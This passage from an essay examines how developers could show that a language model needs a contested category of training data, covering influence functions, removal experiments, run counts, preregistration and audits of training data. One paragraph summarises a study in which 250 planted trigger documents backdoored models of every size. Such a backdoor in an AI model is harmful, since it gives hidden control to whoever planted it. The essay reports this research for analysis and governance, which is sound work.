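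Facts were also hard to remove. Among facts that Wikipedia covered reasonably well, the model trained on it got 20.5% right. After the researchers filtered out the supporting sentences, a new model still got 17.3% right. Most of that knowledge, or the ability to guess well, must have come from something other than those sentences.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such other sources. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, including the one that requires "themselves" rather than "herself" in "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each pattern, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, excluded those that contained the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained five models without these sentences, and again without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

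Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern and in all five models. The extra loss averaged between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing them also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences that merely used the same words as the test. Removing sentences chosen for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the method hadn't just picked sentences that helped with every pattern.

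This is the best evidence here that influence functions can find pretraining data that matters, but it also weakens the case for defending a category on the grounds that it is obviously relevant. Sentences containing the pattern made up at most about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than a fifth for 14 of the 15 patterns. For the five patterns common enough to test, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less harm than removing the influential sentences that didn't. A category can therefore contribute to a capability even when most of the support for that capability comes from text that no sensible filter for the category would select.

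### Do they work on language models at all?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tests. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model almost as safe as before, but after training on a mixture it complied with about 90% of harmful requests, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. Yet none of the three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for more than 7.3% of the harmful answers, while simply comparing the model's internal activations did so for 97.7%.

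The researchers blame approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, since a large change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour much. MAGIC gives the first explanation some support, because it replaced the approximations with an exact calculation and predicted a fine-tuned language model's losses very well. This result also makes the definition less likely to be the main problem, although predicting a loss is easier than predicting whether a model will comply with a request. It isn't clear that using EK-FAC would have helped, because Grosse and colleagues had found it about as accurate as LiSSA, one of the three methods that failed.

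Comparing activations is a good way to find training examples that resemble an answer, but it doesn't predict what would happen without them. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, similar vocabulary was a poor guide to which sentences the models depended on. Similar activations could mislead in the same way when a corpus contains many near-copies.

Because the methods disagree, the choice of method can decide a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after others had given negative results. A company could look for a method that makes contested posts seem indispensable, and a group of authors suing it could do the same for their books. Naming the method before anyone sees the results, or reporting results from several methods, would make this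 harder.

### When an estimate could replace an ablation

Attribution is most useful for deciding which ablation to run. Dai and colleagues' procedure would suit a developer well. The developer would rank the documents, see where the influential ones come from, and then retrain twice, once without those documents and once without a matched random group. In the invented Slovene example, if the most influential documents for slang were mostly film subtitles, the developer would have a reason to doubt that it needs the contested posts and could try subtitles instead. Influence functions can also estimate the effect of adding documents, but they would tend to overstate it for a large group, just as they tend to understate the effect of removing one.

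An estimate can't show that a category is necessary, because it keeps the training recipe fixed and doesn't replace the removed data. It can't firmly refute necessity either, because that requires an actual model that reaches the threshold without the category.

An estimate could sometimes be enough to answer the narrower question of what a small category adds. The developer would first have to test the method on real removals of whole categories of about that size, in a model trained in a similar way. The method would have to predict the size of the effects as well as their order, and the predicted score would have to differ from the threshold by more than the errors in those tests. Neither of the two pretraining studies checked predictions in this way, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Researchers are working on how to estimate the effect of removing groups of examples.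 *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites a new kind of influence function that Heo and colleagues designed to account for interactions between examples.

Suppose that 200 news publishers each supply 0.1% of a corpus, and each wants to know how much its articles improve a model's answers about its own region. The developer could retrain the model 20 times, leaving out a different publisher each time, and compare the results with the estimates. If they matched closely, the developer could reasonably use the estimates for the other 180. But it couldn't add up all 200 estimates to predict the effect of every publisher withdrawing, because the model would lose a fifth of its training data and most of its news.

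## Why a removal experiment can mislead

Retraining a model without a category of data gives more direct evidence than an estimate, but it can still give the wrong answer. A needed category can seem unnecessary if other text teaches the same skill or if the filter missed some of the category. The experiment can also make a category seem needed when it isn't, if the developer removed other useful text along with it or never tried a replacement. Either mistake can happen by chance, or because the developer designed the experiment to support its own case.

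### When two categories teach the same skill

Suppose that product reviews and forum posts both teach a model to recognise sarcasm. These scores are invented.

| Training corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| Reviews and forum posts included | 80 |
| Reviews removed | 80 |
| Forum posts removed | 80 |
| Both removed | 50 |

A developer that removes reviews and forum posts one at a time finds no effect either time. If it then drops both, the model loses 30 points. Both experiments were correct, because the model doesn't need reviews as long as the developer is allowed to use forum posts instead. But if both categories are contested, the developer can't rely on one to replace the other, so it has to test removing them together.

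Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If we only ask what would have happened without each shot, neither seems to be a cause, because the victim would have died anyway. One common answer is to count a shot as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to kill. By that standard, the reviews and the forum posts both contributed to the model's grasp of sarcasm, but that doesn't make either of them necessary.

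Testing every combination of ten categories would take 1,024 corpora. A developer can train fewer models by starting with one trained without any of the ten. If that model reaches the threshold, none of the categories is needed. Otherwise, the developer can add categories back one at a time to see which restore the skill, and use data attribution to choose which combinations to test.

The order of the training data can also hide an effect. *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a study of multilingual models, gave one model all its translated text at the beginning of training. The model learned to translate but had completely lost the ability by later checkpoints, after the translated text had run out. Removing that text would probably have changed the finished model's translation score very little, although the same text might have mattered if it had come later.

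### When the filter misses some of the category

GPT-2 could produce basic French when prompted, although its training corpus was supposed to be in English. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, it learned this from scraps of French on a few training pages, such as a quotation after the words "like they say in French". Someone who believed the corpus contained no French might have concluded that a model could learn the language without seeing any. *Just Go Parallel* describes a similar leak. Models trained without a dedicated set of translations were better at translating words that happened to appear alongside their translations in the mostly English corpus.

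A few hundred documents can be enough to teach a model a simple behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger from 250 such documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack didn't work with 100 documents.

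If a category contains a million documents, a filter that catches 99.9% of them still misses 1,000, four times the 250 this attack needed. But all 250 documents taught the same trick, and a broad skill such as virology involves thousands of facts, more than 250 documents could cover. The result is therefore more relevant to narrow capabilities, such as knowing one laboratory method or one person's address.

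A developer can measure how much a leak matters by deliberately putting some of the category back. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by training small models on all of a set of English children's stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish ones. They found that even a little missed Spanish undid much of the filter's effect. A company could run the same test with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of its contested posts. If 1% of the posts restores most of the score, removing them with a filter that has 99% recall can't show that the model doesn't need them.

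The same researchers tested a training method that leaks less. It stores what the model learns from labelled Spanish stories in a small set of parameters, which they later set to zero. Unlabelled Spanish stories then tend to change those parameters too. When the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens. The method might make removal experiments less sensitive to bad filters. However, it slightly reduced performance on everything else, and Shilov and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 254 million parameters.

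### When the developer removes more than the category

A filter usually removes some related text as well. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the stricter filter did worse on those subjects than the one trained without biology articles alone. This could be mistaken for evidence that chemistry depends on biology, but the stricter filter had removed chemistry articles too.

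The number of training steps can distort the comparison in the other direction. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the remaining topics. Both predicted articles on culture, geography and history slightly better than the unfiltered model did. This extra training could hide a small loss caused by the missing biology. But if the developer reduces the number of steps, the filtered model's scores may fall just because it got less training overall. Since either choice can skew the comparison, it helps to train a third model with an equal amount of similar but uncontested text removed instead.

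A filter can also remove text outside the target category. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared discarding whole pages with removing only the medical tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, discarding pages did more damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Some of that damage therefore came from discarding non-medical text on the same pages.

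A category can also be too broad. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English plus French, German or Spanish. About 2% of their corpus was mixed-language web documents, which contain two languages. Removing these documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, and the score fell in all six translation directions, so neither reduced training nor chance is a plausible explanation.

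Removing all mixed-language documents doesn't show which of them translation needs. To find out, the researchers put back only the documents that gave the same content in both languages, such as thesis abstracts, dictionaries and Airbnb listings. These made up 14% of the mixed-language documents and raised the score to 20.2. Another 72% switched between languages without translating, and putting them back raised the score to just 12.4. In the English and French corpus, many of these came from Pinterest, forums and Amazon reviews. A social media company that tested only the broad category could have claimed that translation depends on its users' posts, when most of the benefit came from dictionaries and theses.

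### When the developer doesn't try a replacement

Even translated text may have a substitute. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on Xhosa text without translations produced most of the improvement in Xhosa translation that fine-tuning on translated text did. The model could already translate French and German, so it presumably had a general ability to translate and mainly needed to learn more Xhosa. An experiment that only removed translated Xhosa text would not have revealed this substitute.

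Later training can also supply a skill that a filtered model seems to lack. The Wikipedia model without biology articles matched the unfiltered model's biology loss after fine-tuning on about 85 million tokens of biology, compared with roughly 137 million in the original corpus. This shows that the biology text needn't be in pretraining, though not that a model can learn biology without it. A developer could therefore add biology later, once it has obtained a smaller licensed collection. A labelled set of abusive messages served a similar purpose for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use the biology missing from their training when it appeared in the prompt. A claim that pretraining needs a category should come with results for both later training and search.

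### How many runs it takes to detect a one-point drop

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a test score between runs that differ only in their random seed. If a developer trains $n$ models on each of two corpora, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, that drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

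$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured $\sigma$ in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) by training ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the parameters' starting values. The last column below applies the formula to their figures for a one-point drop.

| Test | Questions | $\sigma$ (points) | Runs needed per corpus |
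|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 11 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 20 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 73 |

With one run per corpus, the standard error for ARC-Challenge is about 1.1 points, so a one-point drop is almost no evidence of a real difference. Eleven runs on each corpus would take a lot of compute. Even the much smaller models that Shao and colleagues trained needed about 6,144 GPU-hours each, and 22 runs at that size would take around 135,000.

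Even these run counts may be too low, because they use standard deviations averaged over all of training. HumanEval's standard deviation was 1.75 points at the end of training, which would raise the requirement to 49 runs. Changing the order of the data could add more variation. But developers can use steadier measurements. Madaan and colleagues found much less relative noise when they scored the probability a model gave to an answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. A longer test isn't always better. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy predicted the better of two training corpora more reliably than all of MMLU, which has about 14 times as many.

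Averaging over several tests also reduces noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models trained with and without an extra stage of artificial data, using three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that the extra stage either hurt or helped grammar. The average gain on the other tasks was much steadier, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But an average can hide the effect that matters, such as a loss in medicine within a broad exam score.

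*ReScraper* (2026), a paper about cleaning web pages, is a good example of how to report variation between training runs. It trained five small models on each of two corpora, and the worst model from the better corpus still beat the best model from the other. The paper's main comparison, which used one run per corpus, had overstated the average difference by about 14%.

### How the test and threshold decide the verdict

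Shao and colleagues' translation scores show how much depends on the threshold. Suppose the only options are the four corpora they tested.

| Required BLEU score | Corpora that reach it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | All four | The model needs no mixed-language documents |
| 12 | All except the one without mixed-language documents | It needs some, but either kind will do |
| 18 | The full corpus and the one with translations put back | It needs the translations |
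| 21 | Only the full corpus | It needs more than the translations |

A company that wants to keep everything would prefer a threshold of 21, and a critic would prefer 9. With a threshold of 12, translations and language-switching posts are redundant in the same way as the reviews and forum posts. (That verdict is fragile, because the corpus with language-switching posts passes by only 0.4 points.)

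Choosing between these thresholds means deciding how good a translation needs to be. The model trained without mixed-language documents usually conveyed the main idea but lost details. When translating into German, it changed "kids" to "family" in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" and left "immediately" out of a sentence about student grants. Translations like these would probably be good enough for a tourist but not for court interpreting.

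How much the model needed mixed-language documents also depended on the test. Removing the same documents lowered scores for answering questions across languages by about 10% on average, but changed scores for understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

Even the format of a question can affect whether a removal experiment detects a loss. Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The same models scored 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the words of each answer. In the first format, removing almost any category would have seemed harmless, because the models were already scoring at about chance. A critic who wanted to show that a developer doesn't need a category could exploit this by picking a test that is too hard for the models.

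### When the developer controls the evidence

The developer usually chooses the category, the baseline, the test and the threshold, and decides which results to publish. If a category has no effect on ARC-Challenge scores and the developer trains five pairs of models, one in each pair with the category and one without, the most favourable pair will show a benefit of about 1.3 points on average by chance alone. If the developer instead runs one comparison on 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. The developer can therefore make a useless category look valuable without inventing any data, by publishing only the favourable results.

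Preregistration would make this harder. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. Before training, a developer could file a plan with a regulator or a public registry that specifies the category, the filter, the test, the threshold and the number of runs, and then publish every result. But the developer might already have run the experiment privately and registered only the version that worked.

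A complete record of training runs would help expose this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep a structured log of their data mixtures, training runs, approvals and exceptions for particular data sources. An auditor could compare the log with the registered plan, but the developer writes the log and could leave out a run. An experiment that an outside laboratory designed and ran on the developer's corpus would be more convincing. It would take a lot of compute, and the developer would have to share data that it may consider secret or have no right to pass on.

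### Checking what a model was trained on

Readers also have to trust that the developer trained each model on the data it describes. A company could make its users' posts look necessary by secretly training the filtered model on less text, or make them look unnecessary by secretly putting some of the posts back into that model's data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes Proof-of-Training-Data, a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A language model fits text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor checks whether each copy shows this effect for the text it was supposedly trained on just before it was saved. The auditor can also rerun short stretches of training from one saved copy and compare the result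 with the next.

The developer must also derive its random seed, which determines the order of the data, from a hash of the dataset. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes, so it is extremely hard to find a more respectable dataset afterwards and pretend that it produced the same model.

In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, these checks could detect small omissions from the declared data. The new tests added about 1.3% to the compute used in training, not counting any retraining. But the method can miss a modest amount of undeclared text in a few parts of the run, and Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

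Small additions matter because claiming that a model did without a category means claiming that it was not trained on any of that data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset as an unsolved problem. Forged records make this verification harder. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make it seem that the same model had both trained and not trained on certain examples.

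The company Gensyn built a model that allows a stricter check. Ordinary training is hard to repeat exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add them in different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation, so anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. They released the whole dataset and copies of the model saved every 100 steps.

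The run had roughly 85,000 steps, too many for one auditor to replay, so the researchers want many people to share the work. If a developer had tampered with 250 steps, replaying a random 1% of the run would catch at least one of them about 92% of the time. With only five altered steps, the chance would be about 5%, so auditors would have to replay nearly the whole run to rule out a small addition. They would also have to search the published data for anything the filter had missed.

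This precision made training about five times as expensive as usual. Donaghy and colleagues could afford to train on only a tenth as many tokens as a comparable open model, so OPEN-1B scored worse. Developers also couldn't publish the dataset for many of the disputed categories, because the objection is often that they shouldn't have copied the data at all.

Cryptography could let a developer prove facts about its data without showing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such scheme, called ZkAudit. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions about them. An auditor might ask how many documents contain terms from a list of virus names. But proving a whole training run is still too slow for large language models. One earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove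 a single training step for a small image network.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves only a model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model's parameters, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the result without revealing the parameters. Generating a proof for the main calculations in a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. The method would stop a developer from tuning a model to the test or substituting a better one, but it doesn't prove anything about the training data.

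Outsiders can also look for traces of the data in the finished model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines weak evidence from many passages of a book or paper, and controls how often it wrongly flags documents. This method could show that a supposedly filtered model was trained on a large collection of novels. Finding no trace is much weaker evidence than finding one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out the use of a specific record, and argues that developers should commit to their data before training.

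### What a credible demonstration would report

A developer that wanted to convince a sceptical court or regulator would report:

1. The capability, the test and the threshold, all fixed before training, with a reason why users need that score.
2. The rule that defines the category. It should cover the same documents as the decision, whether that concerns one novel or every unlicensed book.
3. The filter's precision and recall on a sample that people have labelled by hand, and the scores of models trained with known amounts of the category put back.
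4. The effect of removing overlapping categories together.
5. The number of tokens in each run, the text that filled the gap, and the effect of removing the same amount of similar but uncontested text.
6. Every substitute it tried, including later training and search, and how much it spent on each.
7. The training settings, tuned separately for each corpus.
8. The score for every seed, and the smallest drop that this number of runs could reliably detect.
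9. Results at several model sizes, because small models don't always predict large ones.
10. Every other test it ran, including those on which removal made no difference.
11. What outsiders checked, and how.

Few published experiments would satisfy the whole list, but an experiment that finds a large effect doesn't have to. Shao and colleagues matched the number of tokens, divided the category into parts and released their data and models. They trained only one model for each language pair and corpus, but this hardly matters when the score falls by an average of 12.5 points. It matters more that they used only one model size and didn't look for a substitute outside the category. A developer claiming a benefit of one or two points, as many do, would need to satisfy almost the whole list.

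### From needed to justified

Even if a developer shows that its model needs a category of data for something useful, it still has to show that it should use that data. Under European data protection law, for example, people's interests can outweigh a real need.

A finding that a model needs certain data can support either side of a dispute, whether over dual-use text or over novels in an American copyright case. A company defending its data could cite O'Brien and colleagues' results as proof that its model needs the biology text they removed. The researchers see the results as a reason to leave such text out, because if a model needs it to learn dangerous biology, removing it makes the model safer. They also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models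 that had learned the material and then received safety training, which strengthens the case for exclusion.

The developer has to apply the same definition of necessity to the benefit and the hazard. If it says that vaccine researchers will lose nothing because they can give the model the missing papers through a search tool, it has to assume that someone building a weapon can do the same. O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of attack, and none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the information in the prompt. If the developer is relying on attackers not having search, it should explain why legitimate users would still have it.

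Personal data can raise the same problem. A model may well need people's posts to answer questions about where they live or who their friends are, but those people don't want it to answer such questions. The posts might also teach it slang, which it could learn from subtitles instead. If so, the developer would need the posts for the harmful capability but not for the useful one, and the experiment would be a good reason to leave them out.

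The hardest case is a category of data that a model needs for both beneficial and hazardous capabilities. The viral proteins that help a model predict drug resistance in HIV might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A developer could train one model and release two versions, as Shilov and colleagues suggest. Their method would keep the sensitive knowledge in separate parameters, which the developer would delete from the public version. Trusted medical researchers could use the full model. This would reduce the conflict between benefit and hazard, but the developer would still have to collect the data and decide whom to trust.
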